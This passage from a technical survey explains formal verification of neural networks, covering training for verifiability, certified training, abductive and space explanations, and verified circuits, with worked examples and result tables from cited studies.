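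Low precision can also help if the network computes only with integers, because integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided no number exceeds the format's range. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) encodes a network's integer arithmetic bit by bit, so the solver checks the same calculation that the processor performs. Storing the weights as integers is not enough, because the rounding errors return if the program converts them to floating point before adding.

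Language-model servers add a further difficulty because they process several users' requests in one batch. If the server uses a different routine for a larger batch, the order of additions can change, and the same prompt can produce slightly different scores. A proof about the deployed model would then have to cover every routine the server might use.

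## Networks trained or built to be easier to verify

Verifiers normally take a finished network as given, but developers can make the network easier to verify. They can train it so that fewer of its ReLUs are unstable, train it on the bounds that a verifier would compute, or build it from true/false parts that suit a SAT solver.

### Training for stable ReLUs

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty for unstable ReLUs to the training objective. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the penalty is

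−tanh(1 + l·u)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. For a stable ReLU, l and u have the same sign, so their product is positive and the penalty is low. For an unstable one, the product is negative and the penalty rises.

| l | u | State | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Stable | −0.999 |
| −0.1 | 2 | Unstable, but nearly stable | −0.66 |
| −2 | 2 | Unstable | 0.995 |

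The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat at every training step. The intervals can be too wide but never too narrow, so the penalty applies to every unstable ReLU and to some stable ones.

Xiao and colleagues also simplified the network in more familiar ways, by penalizing large weights, setting weights below 0.001 to zero, and removing ReLUs that were almost always in the same state on the training images. The table shows the results of adding these steps one at a time for an MNIST network at ε = 0.1, verified with MIPVerify. "Clean accuracy" is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

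| Training | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| Plus penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22 s |
| Plus removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 12 s |
| Plus removal of one-sided ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| Plus stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

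The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each, while the others cover the whole test set with a limit of two minutes each. The averages include timeouts, so the 2,970 seconds partly reflects the longer limit. Even so, most of the improvement came before the stability penalty was added. The penalty then made solving 13 times as fast and lowered accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point.

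The stability penalty reduced clean accuracy more on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, it cut the mean solve time from 22 to 14 seconds and raised the proved share only from 45.53% to 45.93%, while clean accuracy fell from 64.64% to 61.12%. At ε = 8/255, solve time fell from 83 to 22 seconds and the proved share rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%.

The penalty raised the proved share at 8/255, but the original network may still have been more robust. Without the penalty, the true share of robust images was between 7.09% (the share proved robust) and 31.28% (the share on which attacks failed). With the penalty, it was between 20.27% and 22.74%. The first range is wide because MIPVerify ran out of time on about a quarter of the images.

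### Training for the solver's relaxation

In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) studied networks that stand in for a complicated function while a mixed-integer solver searches for the input with the lowest output. These networks predict a number instead of a class, but the solver uses the same big-M encoding as MIPVerify.

Tsay tested three new penalties:

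- the average width of the ReLUs' input ranges, u − l
- the average distance to stability, which for an unstable ReLU is the smaller of −l and u
- the relaxation gap, which is the difference between the network's output at a training point and the most extreme output that the linear relaxation allows there

In the two-ReLU network from the section on mixed-integer programming, for example, the output at (1, 0) is 2 but the relaxation allows 3, so the gap is 1. Computing this penalty requires solving a linear program at each training step.

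The largest networks in these tests had five inputs and 250 ReLUs. With each penalty at its lowest strength, the averages were:

| Penalty | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | Over 1,800 s |
| Xiao and colleagues' stability penalty | 247 | Over 1,800 s |
| Distance to stability | 108 | 25.6 s |
| Relaxation gap | 250 | 20.5 s |
| Range width | 94 | 3.8 s |
| Range width and relaxation gap | 88 | 0.5 s |

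Solve times in Tsay's experiments fell by up to four orders of magnitude. The gap penalty made the relaxation almost exact at the training points but left every ReLU unstable, so the solver still had to branch. Combining it with the width penalty addressed both the loose relaxation and the unstable ReLUs.

Tsay suggests that Xiao and colleagues' penalty failed here because its training signal is too weak. The tanh curve is almost flat for a range such as −2 to 2, so a small improvement in the bounds hardly changes the penalty. Wide ranges are also more common in this setting, because the solver searches the function's whole domain instead of a small region around one image.

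On three simpler functions, the combined penalty at its lowest strength slightly reduced the average error of five-layer networks. At 100 times that strength, the error was 43 times as high as without a penalty. Training with the combined penalty also took four to ten times as long, although developers spend this extra time only once per network.

### Certified training

Ordinary training reduces a network's loss, a measure of its error, on each training image. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst altered image an attack can find. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the loss over all alterations within ε, usually computed by passing intervals through the network.

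Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs, and its loss on a photograph of a cat is ln(1 + e^(dog score − cat score)).

| Scores used | Cat | Dog | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 3.5 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Worst alteration found by an attack | 3 | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| Lowest possible cat score, highest possible dog score | 2 | 3 | 1.31 |

The true worst-case loss is between 0.44 and 1.31. Certified training adjusts the weights to lower the upper bound of 1.31. Once the lower bound on the cat score exceeds the upper bound on the dog score, the intervals prove that no alteration within ε can change the answer.

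Training with interval bounds, which are among the loosest, currently gives better results than training with tighter bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier research that attributes this to tighter relaxations making the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimize.

Training on interval bounds alone considerably reduces clean accuracy, so newer methods also use adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted average of the attack's loss and the interval loss. In the example, equal weights would make this average about 0.88. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains the network to respond to altered images the way an adversarially trained "teacher" network responds to the originals, and adds the interval loss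 to this objective.

The combined losses are no longer upper bounds on the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove robustness, and a verifier has to prove it after training.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned four methods with the same automated search, then verified the resulting networks with α,β-CROWN. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. Some of the CIFAR-10 results were:

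| Method | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 2/255 | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| Intervals only | 2/255 | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| Intervals only | 8/255 | 50.98% | 35.35% |

At both values of ε, these networks have higher clean and certified accuracy than those Xiao and colleagues trained with the stability penalty. The gap also reflects eight years of progress in network design and verifiers. Melis and colleagues report state-of-the-art certified accuracy for AD-CERT on several benchmarks, so the best current figures may be somewhat higher.

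Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled for the larger ε. Training on intervals alone, the oldest method they tested, matches the newest ones on certified accuracy when it is well tuned.

All these figures are also somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the training settings based on results on the test images, a common practice in this field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, the results were almost always worse.

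Certified training also reduces how much a verifier has to branch. In earlier results for MTL-IBP at ε = 8/255, CROWN proved robustness for 34.64% of the test images without branching, and a full search raised this only to 35.44%. At ε = 2/255, branching raised the share more, from 51.35% to 63.24%.

A full search still takes a lot of computing time. Verifying Kaulen and colleagues' selected MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, it took 208 hours and led to the same set of best networks. They recommend designing training methods that make networks quick to verify instead of allowing verifiers more time.

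### Binarized networks and SAT

The binarized networks from the section on mixed-integer programming suit a SAT solver because their hidden neurons already behave like true/false variables. Take a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ that outputs 1 if at least two of the statements "x₁", "x₂" and "not x₃" are true. Six clauses describe it exactly:

- not y, or x₁, or x₂
- not y, or x₁, or not x₃
- not y, or x₂, or not x₃
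- y, or not x₁, or not x₂
- y, or not x₁, or x₃
- y, or not x₂, or x₃

The first three allow y to be true only if at least two of the statements hold, and the last three force y to be true if at least two do. The encoding needs no relaxation, and the solver makes no rounding errors.

Counting requirements make such a list very long. For a neuron that requires at least 50 of 100 statements to be true, the first half alone would have about 10²⁹ clauses. Practical encodings keep the formula small by adding variables that keep a running count or sort the inputs, but this makes the solver's search harder.

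Narodytska and colleagues used SAT solvers to verify binarized networks in 2018. Jia and Rinard, who later attacked MIPVerify's proofs, also worked on exact verification of these networks. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021) describes SAT as often the preferred method for binarized networks, but reports that SAT-based verification in general had reached networks of at most about 20,000 neurons.

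### Networks of logic gates

A logic-gate network replaces neurons with gates such as AND, XOR and NAND, each with two true/false inputs. The connections are random and fixed, and training chooses the gates. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 possible two-input gates, which lets gradient descent adjust the weights. The finished network uses a single gate in each position. Each output is assigned to a class, and the network predicts the class with the most true outputs.

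Any two-input gate needs at most four clauses, one for each combination of inputs. A network of 900 gates therefore needs no more than 3,600 clauses, apart from those for the final count.

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this encoding to check fairness over all possible inputs instead of around individual test points. The formula contains two copies of the network. It requires their inputs to match except in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, the first copy's confidence to exceed a threshold, and the two predictions to differ. If the SAT solver proves that no solution exists, changing that attribute alone never changes a prediction made with confidence above the threshold.

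The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and were trained on tables of personal data, such as census and credit records. Each search for the lowest threshold at which a network satisfies the fairness property was limited to eight hours. All the searches for gender and ethnicity finished except those for the larger networks on one credit dataset. For one of the largest networks, with 300 gates per layer, every fairness query took less than 10 seconds.

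For two of the datasets, Kresse and colleagues compare this with earlier work on conventional networks of similar accuracy, where a straightforward SMT encoding could verify only one network within three days. The two studies checked slightly different properties, so the comparison does not directly measure the speedup.

Counting again took the most time. Adding gates to the output layer made verification much slower, while adding them to earlier layers had little effect. But extra gates also improved accuracy most in the output layer. On the census data, a network with 300 gates in the output layer and 150 in each earlier layer reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the largest network that kept 150 output gates.

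Some of the proofs were also vacuous. For robustness to larger changes in the census data, the lowest safe confidence threshold was one that no input could reach, so the guarantee never applied to an actual decision.

Other researchers have trained logic-gate networks on CIFAR-10, but Kresse and colleagues verified only classifiers for tabular data and left complex images to future work.

### Does verifiability cost capability?

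The strongest objection to these methods is that developers have to give up capability to get a proof. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers classify well over 90% of test images correctly, compared with about 82% for the best certified network at ε = 2/255 and 56% at 8/255. A developer competing on capability has little reason to accept that loss.

Part of this loss comes from robustness itself, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy even though it doesn't make a network easy to verify. The rest seems to depend on how much spare capacity the network has. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their penalty reduces accuracy only slightly on MNIST because most networks are larger than their task requires. Tsay's results fit this explanation, since weak penalties did not increase the average error of most networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same kind of penalty lowered accuracy by ten percentage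 points, so there is little reason to expect no loss on harder tasks.

One reply is that developers need to verify only part of the system. Suppose a large, unverified network plans a robot's movements, and a small, verified network sets a speed limit based on the distance to the nearest person. If every command must stay within that limit, the proof about the small network holds whatever the large one does. The large network keeps its full capability, and the robot loses only the speeds above the limit.

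This works only if the distance reading is correct and no command can bypass the limit. The rule must also be precise enough to verify, and an ordinary program could often enforce such a rule without a second network. A verified network is most useful where the correct behavior is precise but takes too much memory or computation to produce directly, as with the two-gigabyte table behind ACAS Xu. Such a guard is harder to build for a chatbot because nobody can define harmful text as a set of numerical ranges.

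None of these experiments involved a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The standard test network for certified training is a seven-layer image classifier. The hardest dataset in Kaulen and colleagues' study has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, and the highest certified accuracy they list for it is 30.67%, at ε = 1/255. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, these training methods could handle only a narrow range of network designs until very recently. Applying them to a language model would first require useful bounds for its architecture, the transformer.

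## Explaining a prediction by a minimal set of input features

A verifier can also help explain a single prediction. It holds some input features fixed, lets the others vary, and checks whether the prediction can change. If the prediction can't change, the fixed features are enough to guarantee it.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, turned this idea into a definition. Let f be a classifier, x an input and c the class that f assigns to x. A set S of features is sufficient if every input x′ in the domain satisfies

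x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S ⟹ f(x′) = c

A set S of input features is sufficient for the prediction on an input x if every input that agrees with x on S gets the same class. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any one of its features. To test S, the solver looks for an input that agrees with x on S but gets a different class.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that diagnoses flu in a patient who sneezes, has a headache, weighs 70 kg and is 40 years old. If sneezing and headache form an abductive explanation, the network diagnoses flu in everyone with both symptoms, whatever their weight and age, but neither symptom alone guarantees that diagnosis.

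### What feature scores leave open

The most widely used explanation methods give no such guarantee. SHAP, for instance, runs the model on many altered inputs and scores each feature by its estimated contribution, but the scores don't establish what the model does on inputs outside that sample. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes how such an explanation could mislead a dermatologist. It might mention only a patient's skin lesions, although the model diagnoses patients with similar lesions differently depending on their skin tone.

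*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) tested SHAP on small image classifiers in which some pixels were not connected to the rest of the network and so could not affect the output. These pixels made up 57% of those SHAP marked as relevant with 10,000 samples, and 37% with a million. Both figures depend on the score threshold for relevance, and the decline suggests that much of the error comes from sampling. An abductive explanation never contains an unconnected pixel, because changing that pixel's value cannot change the prediction.

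### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is to start with every feature fixed and free them one by one. Each time the algorithm frees a feature, the solver checks whether the prediction can change. If it can, the algorithm fixes the feature again and keeps it in the explanation; otherwise, the feature stays free.

Take the function f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) at the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1.

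| Feature freed | Still fixed at 1 | Can the output change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂, x₃ | Yes, at (0, 1, 1) | Keep x₁ |
| x₂ | x₁, x₃ | No | Leave x₂ free |
| x₃ | x₁ | Yes, at (1, 0, 0) | Keep x₃ |

The explanation is {x₁, x₃}. One pass over the features is enough because later steps only free more of them, so the counterexample that justified keeping a feature remains possible.

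The result is minimal, but it need not be the smallest explanation. For the function x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1, 1, 1), the algorithm first frees x₁, which it can do because x₂ and x₃ keep the output at 1. It must then keep both and returns {x₂, x₃}, although {x₁} alone would be enough.

Ignatiev and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding a smallest explanation. Each time the solver finds a counterexample to a proposed set, the algorithm records which features changed, because any sufficient set must contain at least one of them. It then proposes a smallest set that includes at least one feature from each recorded group. When the solver finds no counterexample, the proposed set is a smallest explanation. This can take exponentially many solver calls, while the deletion algorithm needs only one per feature, so in practice researchers mostly compute minimal explanations.

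### When the verifier answers "unknown"

A fast, incomplete verifier may return "unknown" when the algorithm frees a feature. The safe response is to keep the feature in the explanation, as if the prediction could change.

In the first example, suppose the verifier returns "unknown" for x₂. The algorithm keeps x₂ and goes on to free x₃, with x₁ and x₂ fixed. Since x₂ and x₃ play the same role in the function, this query is just as hard as the last one, and the verifier may well fail again. The algorithm then returns {x₁, x₂, x₃}. Fixing all three still guarantees the output, but the set is no longer minimal, because either x₂ or x₃ could go. (If the verifier does settle the second query, the algorithm returns {x₁, x₂}, which happens to be minimal.)

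Sufficiency requires only a sound verifier, because the algorithm frees a feature only after a proof that the prediction cannot change. Minimality also requires a counterexample for every feature in the explanation. An incomplete verifier can leave unnecessary features in the explanation, but the explanation is still sufficient. An unsound verifier can make the explanation false by freeing a feature that matters.

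The counterexamples show which features are certainly needed. If a sensitive feature such as gender appears in an explanation, a counterexample shows that the model's decision can depend on it. Without one, the feature may have been included only because the verifier ran out of time.

An exact solver can restore minimality if it takes over whenever the fast verifier fails. Gomes and colleagues first pass intervals through the network. If the intervals prove that a feature is unnecessary, the researchers free that feature. Otherwise, they use the intervals to simplify the mixed-integer program before solving it with CPLEX. The explanations are the same as with the solver alone. For 20 MNIST images and a network with six layers of eight neurons, the total time fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds. With a four-layer version, it rose from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds because the exact queries were already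 fairly fast.

### Explanations and adversarial examples

If the algorithm let every pixel of an image change by up to ε at once, the solver's query would be an ordinary local robustness query. Wu and colleagues use this connection in their tool VeriX. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the prediction when the other pixels can change by at most ε. Any adversarial example within ε must therefore change at least one pixel in the explanation. If the image has no adversarial example within ε, the explanation is empty.

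VeriX runs the deletion algorithm with an existing verifier. For each pixel it keeps, it returns a counterexample showing how a small change could alter the prediction. For a handwritten 2, the explanation included parts of the dark background as well as the strokes, because white pixels there could have turned the digit into a 0 or a 3.

The size of the explanation depends on the order in which VeriX frees the pixels, so VeriX first ranks them by how sensitive the prediction is to each. It still needs one query per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents its successor, VeriX+, which aims to produce smaller explanations in less time. VeriX+ tests whole groups of pixels and splits a group in half if the proof fails (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, *FAME*, 2026). This gives the same result as testing pixels one at a time, with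 fewer queries.

The verifier has to let all the pixels in a group vary at the same time. In the first example, freeing either x₂ or x₃ alone cannot change the output, but freeing both can.

### FAME: bounds in place of exact queries

VeriX+ relies on the exact solver Marabou, which is too slow for larger networks. Boumazouza and colleagues replaced it with CROWN, which propagates linear bounds backward through a network. CROWN gives a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each other label and the most each pixel could reduce that lead.

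Suppose the guaranteed lead is 10 when no pixel changes, and three pixels can reduce it by at most 2, 3 and 7. FAME can free the first two together, because the lead stays at 5 or more. It cannot free all three, because they could reduce the lead by 12. Choosing the largest batch is a knapsack problem, like the choice of tests in the first section, with a separate limit for each wrong label. A mixed-integer solver can find it, but a greedy rule was about ten times as fast and, on average, left at most about nine more features in the explanation.

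The bounds are often too loose if every pixel can vary, so FAME first assumes that only a limited number change at once. After freeing a batch of pixels, it recalculates the bounds and searches for another batch.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on handwritten digits and traffic signs. The last column shows the results when VeriX+ removes any unnecessary features FAME left in.

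| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

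On three of the four networks, FAME's explanations were smaller than VeriX+'s, even though only VeriX+ guarantees minimality. This is possible because one minimal explanation can be much larger than another. The exact clean-up removed fewer than nine features on average, so relying on the incomplete verifier had left few unnecessary features in the explanations. But these networks are tiny. The fully connected digit classifier has two hidden layers of ten neurons.

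The largest test used a residual network for CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε = 2/255. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory, while FAME finished for all 100 images. On average, a single round of batch freeing freed about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 in 32 minutes. The full procedure should free at least as many, but Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241, presumably over a different set of images. With 241 pixels free, the explanation still contains about three quarters of the image, and nobody knows how many of the remaining pixels are necessary.

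### SAT in hours, SMT in minutes

For exact explanations, the encoding can matter more than the size of the network. Kar and colleagues studied binary spiking networks, in which a neuron adds incoming pulses over time and sends a pulse when the total reaches a threshold. Their SAT formula has to explicitly encode which combinations of inputs reach the threshold, which is the same difficulty that counting causes in binarized networks. An SMT solver can add the inputs directly. The table shows averages for networks that distinguish three digits.

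| Hidden neurons | SAT | SMT | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.1 hours | 192 s | 98 |
| 16 | 5.8 hours | 483 s | 214 |
| 32 | 10.7 hours | 491 s | 164 |

For networks that recognize all ten digits, SMT took between 16 minutes and an hour, and the explanations had 280 to 437 pixels.

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) instead divided the input domain into up to three slices and simplified the network within each. This cut computation time by about 40% for deeper networks on some datasets, but the extra work often outweighed the gain on small ones.

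### Are the explanations useful?

A person can understand a rule about two symptoms, but hardly one that fixes 437 pixels at exact values. Explanations of tabular data are shorter, but they can apply to almost nobody, as with a rule for applicants who earn exactly 41,370 euros. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) object in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* that an abductive explanation covers a region of zero volume because it fixes features at single values.

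One response is to use what researchers call an inflated explanation, which gives ranges instead of values. Another is to use what Labbaf and colleagues call a space explanation, which can be any formula that guarantees the prediction. Suppose a model approves a loan if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, both scaled between 0 and 1. An applicant has x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.8.

| Explanation | Condition | Share of possible inputs covered |
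|---|---|---|
| Abductive | x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.8 | A single point |
| Inflated, income first | x₁ ≥ 0.2 and x₂ ≥ 0.8 | 16% |
| Inflated, more evenly | x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 25% |
| Space | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 50% |

If the algorithm widens the income range as far as possible, it can no longer lower the limit on savings. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) avoids this by limiting the first expansions. The resulting explanations covered up to 73% more instances than those produced by widening each range fully in turn, but computation time rose by 56%.

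Labbaf and colleagues obtain space explanations from the solver's proof that the input cannot belong to another class. They apply Craig interpolation to this proof to get a weaker condition that still rules out the other classes. For a heart-attack classifier with 13 features, this took one query and 0.04 seconds, while an abductive explanation took 13 queries and 0.08 seconds. But the space explanation had 51 inequalities, while the abductive explanation fixed about eight features. An exhaustive reduction cut the inequalities to about six in 8 seconds, but it timed out on MNIST.

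*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to fully connected networks with up to 14 layers, while the earlier version never finished on networks with more than four. The new version fixes many of the ReLUs in the state they have for the given input, which makes the query much easier to solve, and adds those states to the explanation as conditions. The resulting formulas can be megabytes long, so users need another program to interpret them.

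The size of an explanation also depends on the input domain. For the function x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), {x₁} alone is sufficient if x₂ and x₃ are never both 0 in practice. For images, the full domain includes random noise that no camera would produce, and an explanation may need many pixels to exclude it. Limiting changes to ε avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only changes within ε. A set of pixels that is sufficient for one ε is sufficient for every smaller one, and for a small enough ε the explanation may be empty. A short explanation is therefore informative only if its domain covers the changes the reader cares about.

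A more serious problem for auditing is that one prediction can have several valid explanations. Suppose a bank uses the same function again, refusing a loan if the applicant has a low income and either has no savings or lives in a certain district. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, {low income, no savings} and {low income, district} are equally valid explanations. The bank can get the one without the district by choosing the order in which the algorithm frees the features. That explanation is true, but it hides that the district would decide the outcome for a low-income applicant with savings.

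An auditor can find the features that every explanation must contain by letting each feature vary while the others stay fixed and checking whether the prediction can change. In this example, low income is the only such feature. To find out whether the model ever uses the district, the auditor needs a query about all applicants instead of one, like the fairness queries that Kresse and colleagues ran on logic-gate networks.

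## Choosing circuits, neurons and data with a proof that the choice is best

An abductive explanation selects input features. Researchers have used similar searches to select the parts of a network that produce a behavior, the neurons that best reveal a concept, and the examples most worth labeling. Each item gets a variable zᵢ, which is 1 if we choose the item and 0 otherwise, and the task is to

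maximize score(z) subject to z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ ≤ k

along with any further constraints. Some versions reverse the roles and look for the fewest items that meet a requirement.

Suppose a tester knows of six faults in a model and has time to run two of these three prompts:

| Prompt | Faults it exposes |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

Suppose the task is to choose two of three prompts, A, B and C, to expose as many of six faults as possible. A greedy method picks whichever prompt adds the most faults at each step. It starts with A, which exposes four, and then B or C adds only one more, for a total of five. B and C together expose all six. An exact solver returns B and C with a proof that no pair does better. If it has to stop early, it still gives the best pair found so far and an upper limit, such as "five found, at most six possible". With three prompts, every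 pair can be checked by hand, but there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five prompts from 1,000.

### Circuits that provably match the network

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim accounts for a given behavior. They usually test this claim by replacing the activations outside the circuit with constants, such as zero (called patching), and checking that the output stays about the same on sample inputs. A circuit that passes this test can still fail on inputs almost identical to the samples.

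Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the samples with a verifier. For a network G and a circuit C, they require

|f_C(x) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every x within ε of the chosen images

where f is the score of the correct class and δ is a tolerance.

Verifiers usually take a single network as input, so Hadad and colleagues copy the network, patch everything outside the circuit in the copy, and connect the copy and the original to a shared input layer. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks whether the two networks' scores can differ by more than δ.

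The shared input makes the proof easier. Suppose the full network computes x + 0.1·ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1, and the circuit computes x. If we bound the two outputs separately, their ranges are 0 to 1.05 and 0 to 1, so the difference could be as large as 1.05. In the stacked network, the two x terms cancel and the difference is at most 0.05.

Hadad and colleagues find a circuit with a greedy pass like the one for abductive explanations, but this pass goes through the network's components, from the last layer to the first. The components are neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others. The pass removes a component only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still matches. They compare this with a version that checks only three sample images.

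| Network | Components | Kept, samples only | Of these circuits, robust | Kept, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampling version took less than half a second on every network (0.23 seconds on CIFAR-10). All the verified circuits are robust by construction, since the algorithm never removes a component without a proof. The guarantee required only a few extra components, which is the more informative result.

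Sampling does worse under some criteria than others. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tested a criterion that requires the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under that criterion, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, but the sampled circuits averaged only 5 neurons, compared with 12 for the verified ones. The verified circuits were also larger when the input region was larger. Under the original criterion, the verified MNIST circuits kept 14.5 of the 34 neurons at ε = 0.005 and 29 at ε = 0.05.

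Zero is also an arbitrary value that a neuron may never output in normal operation. For a second guarantee, Hadad and colleagues let the components outside the circuit take any activations that the full network could produce on inputs near the original. The stacked network now has two inputs. The circuit receives the original image, and the full network receives a varying image and supplies the activations for the components outside the circuit.

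Of the CIFAR-10 circuits found with zero-patching, 46.4% met this standard, excluding the 31% of cases in which a check timed out. The verified circuits took an average of an hour and a half to find. They kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they explain little, even with a proof.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers want circuits to be small, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades with a toy network that combines six components by XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

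- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The pairs v₂, v₃ and v₄, v₅ cancel, so the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit matches if it outputs x₂ for all inputs.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | v₂, v₄ |
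| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The second example contains two useless components. Removing only v₂ leaves v₃ with nothing to cancel it, so the output changes, but removing both does no harm. (The paper's own example of the weakest grade is v₁ to v₅. That set is in fact locally minimal as well, because removing any one of the five changes the output.)

The weaker grades of minimality take much less computation to reach. A binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit removes the first half of the components. If the circuit still matches, it removes half of the rest, and otherwise it puts half of the removed ones back. It continues until one more removal would break the match. For 72 filters, this takes at most seven checks, while a single greedy pass takes 72. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed guarantees local minimality but can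 take 2,628 checks.

The distinction also affects circuits in language models. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examined the criteria from an influential study of one such circuit and found that a circuit can pass as faithful, complete and minimal but still contain a smaller circuit that passes all three tests.

### When one greedy pass is enough

In the XOR network, v₁ alone matches, but v₁ and v₂ together do not. A criterion is monotonic if adding components to a matching circuit never stops it from matching. With a monotonic criterion, one greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit because, as with abductive explanations, a component needed early in the pass is still needed later.

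Hadad and colleagues prove that their criterion is monotonic under three conditions. The circuit must satisfy the input and patching guarantees together, the patching range must include the input range, and activations from different inputs must combine freely. The last condition means that if one image produces one component's activation and a second image produces another's, some third image in the range must produce both.

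A network with several layers can hardly meet this condition as literally stated. The first layer's activations determine the second layer's, so no input can combine one image's first-layer activations with different second-layer activations from another image. The proofs that a circuit is subset-minimal or as small as possible depend on monotonicity, so they are less secure than the proofs that it matches the network, which do not.

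### The smallest circuit as a hitting set

Even with a monotonic criterion, a greedy pass can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose a circuit matches if it contains a, at least one of b and c, and at least one of c and d. If the greedy pass removes c first, it must then keep a, b and d, even though the smallest matching circuit contains only a and c.

A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks the match. Here {a}, {b, c} and {c, d} are blocking sets, and every other blocking set contains one of them. With a monotonic criterion, every matching circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. Finding the smallest circuit therefore means solving

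minimize a + b + c + d subject to a ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1 and c + d ≥ 1

where each variable is 0 or 1. The solution, a and c, is a minimum hitting set, the smallest set that shares a member with every set on a list. Hadad and colleagues compute it with a MaxSAT solver, a SAT solver that must satisfy some clauses and satisfies as many of the others as it can. The constraints are the compulsory clauses, and "not a", "not b" and so on are the optional ones.

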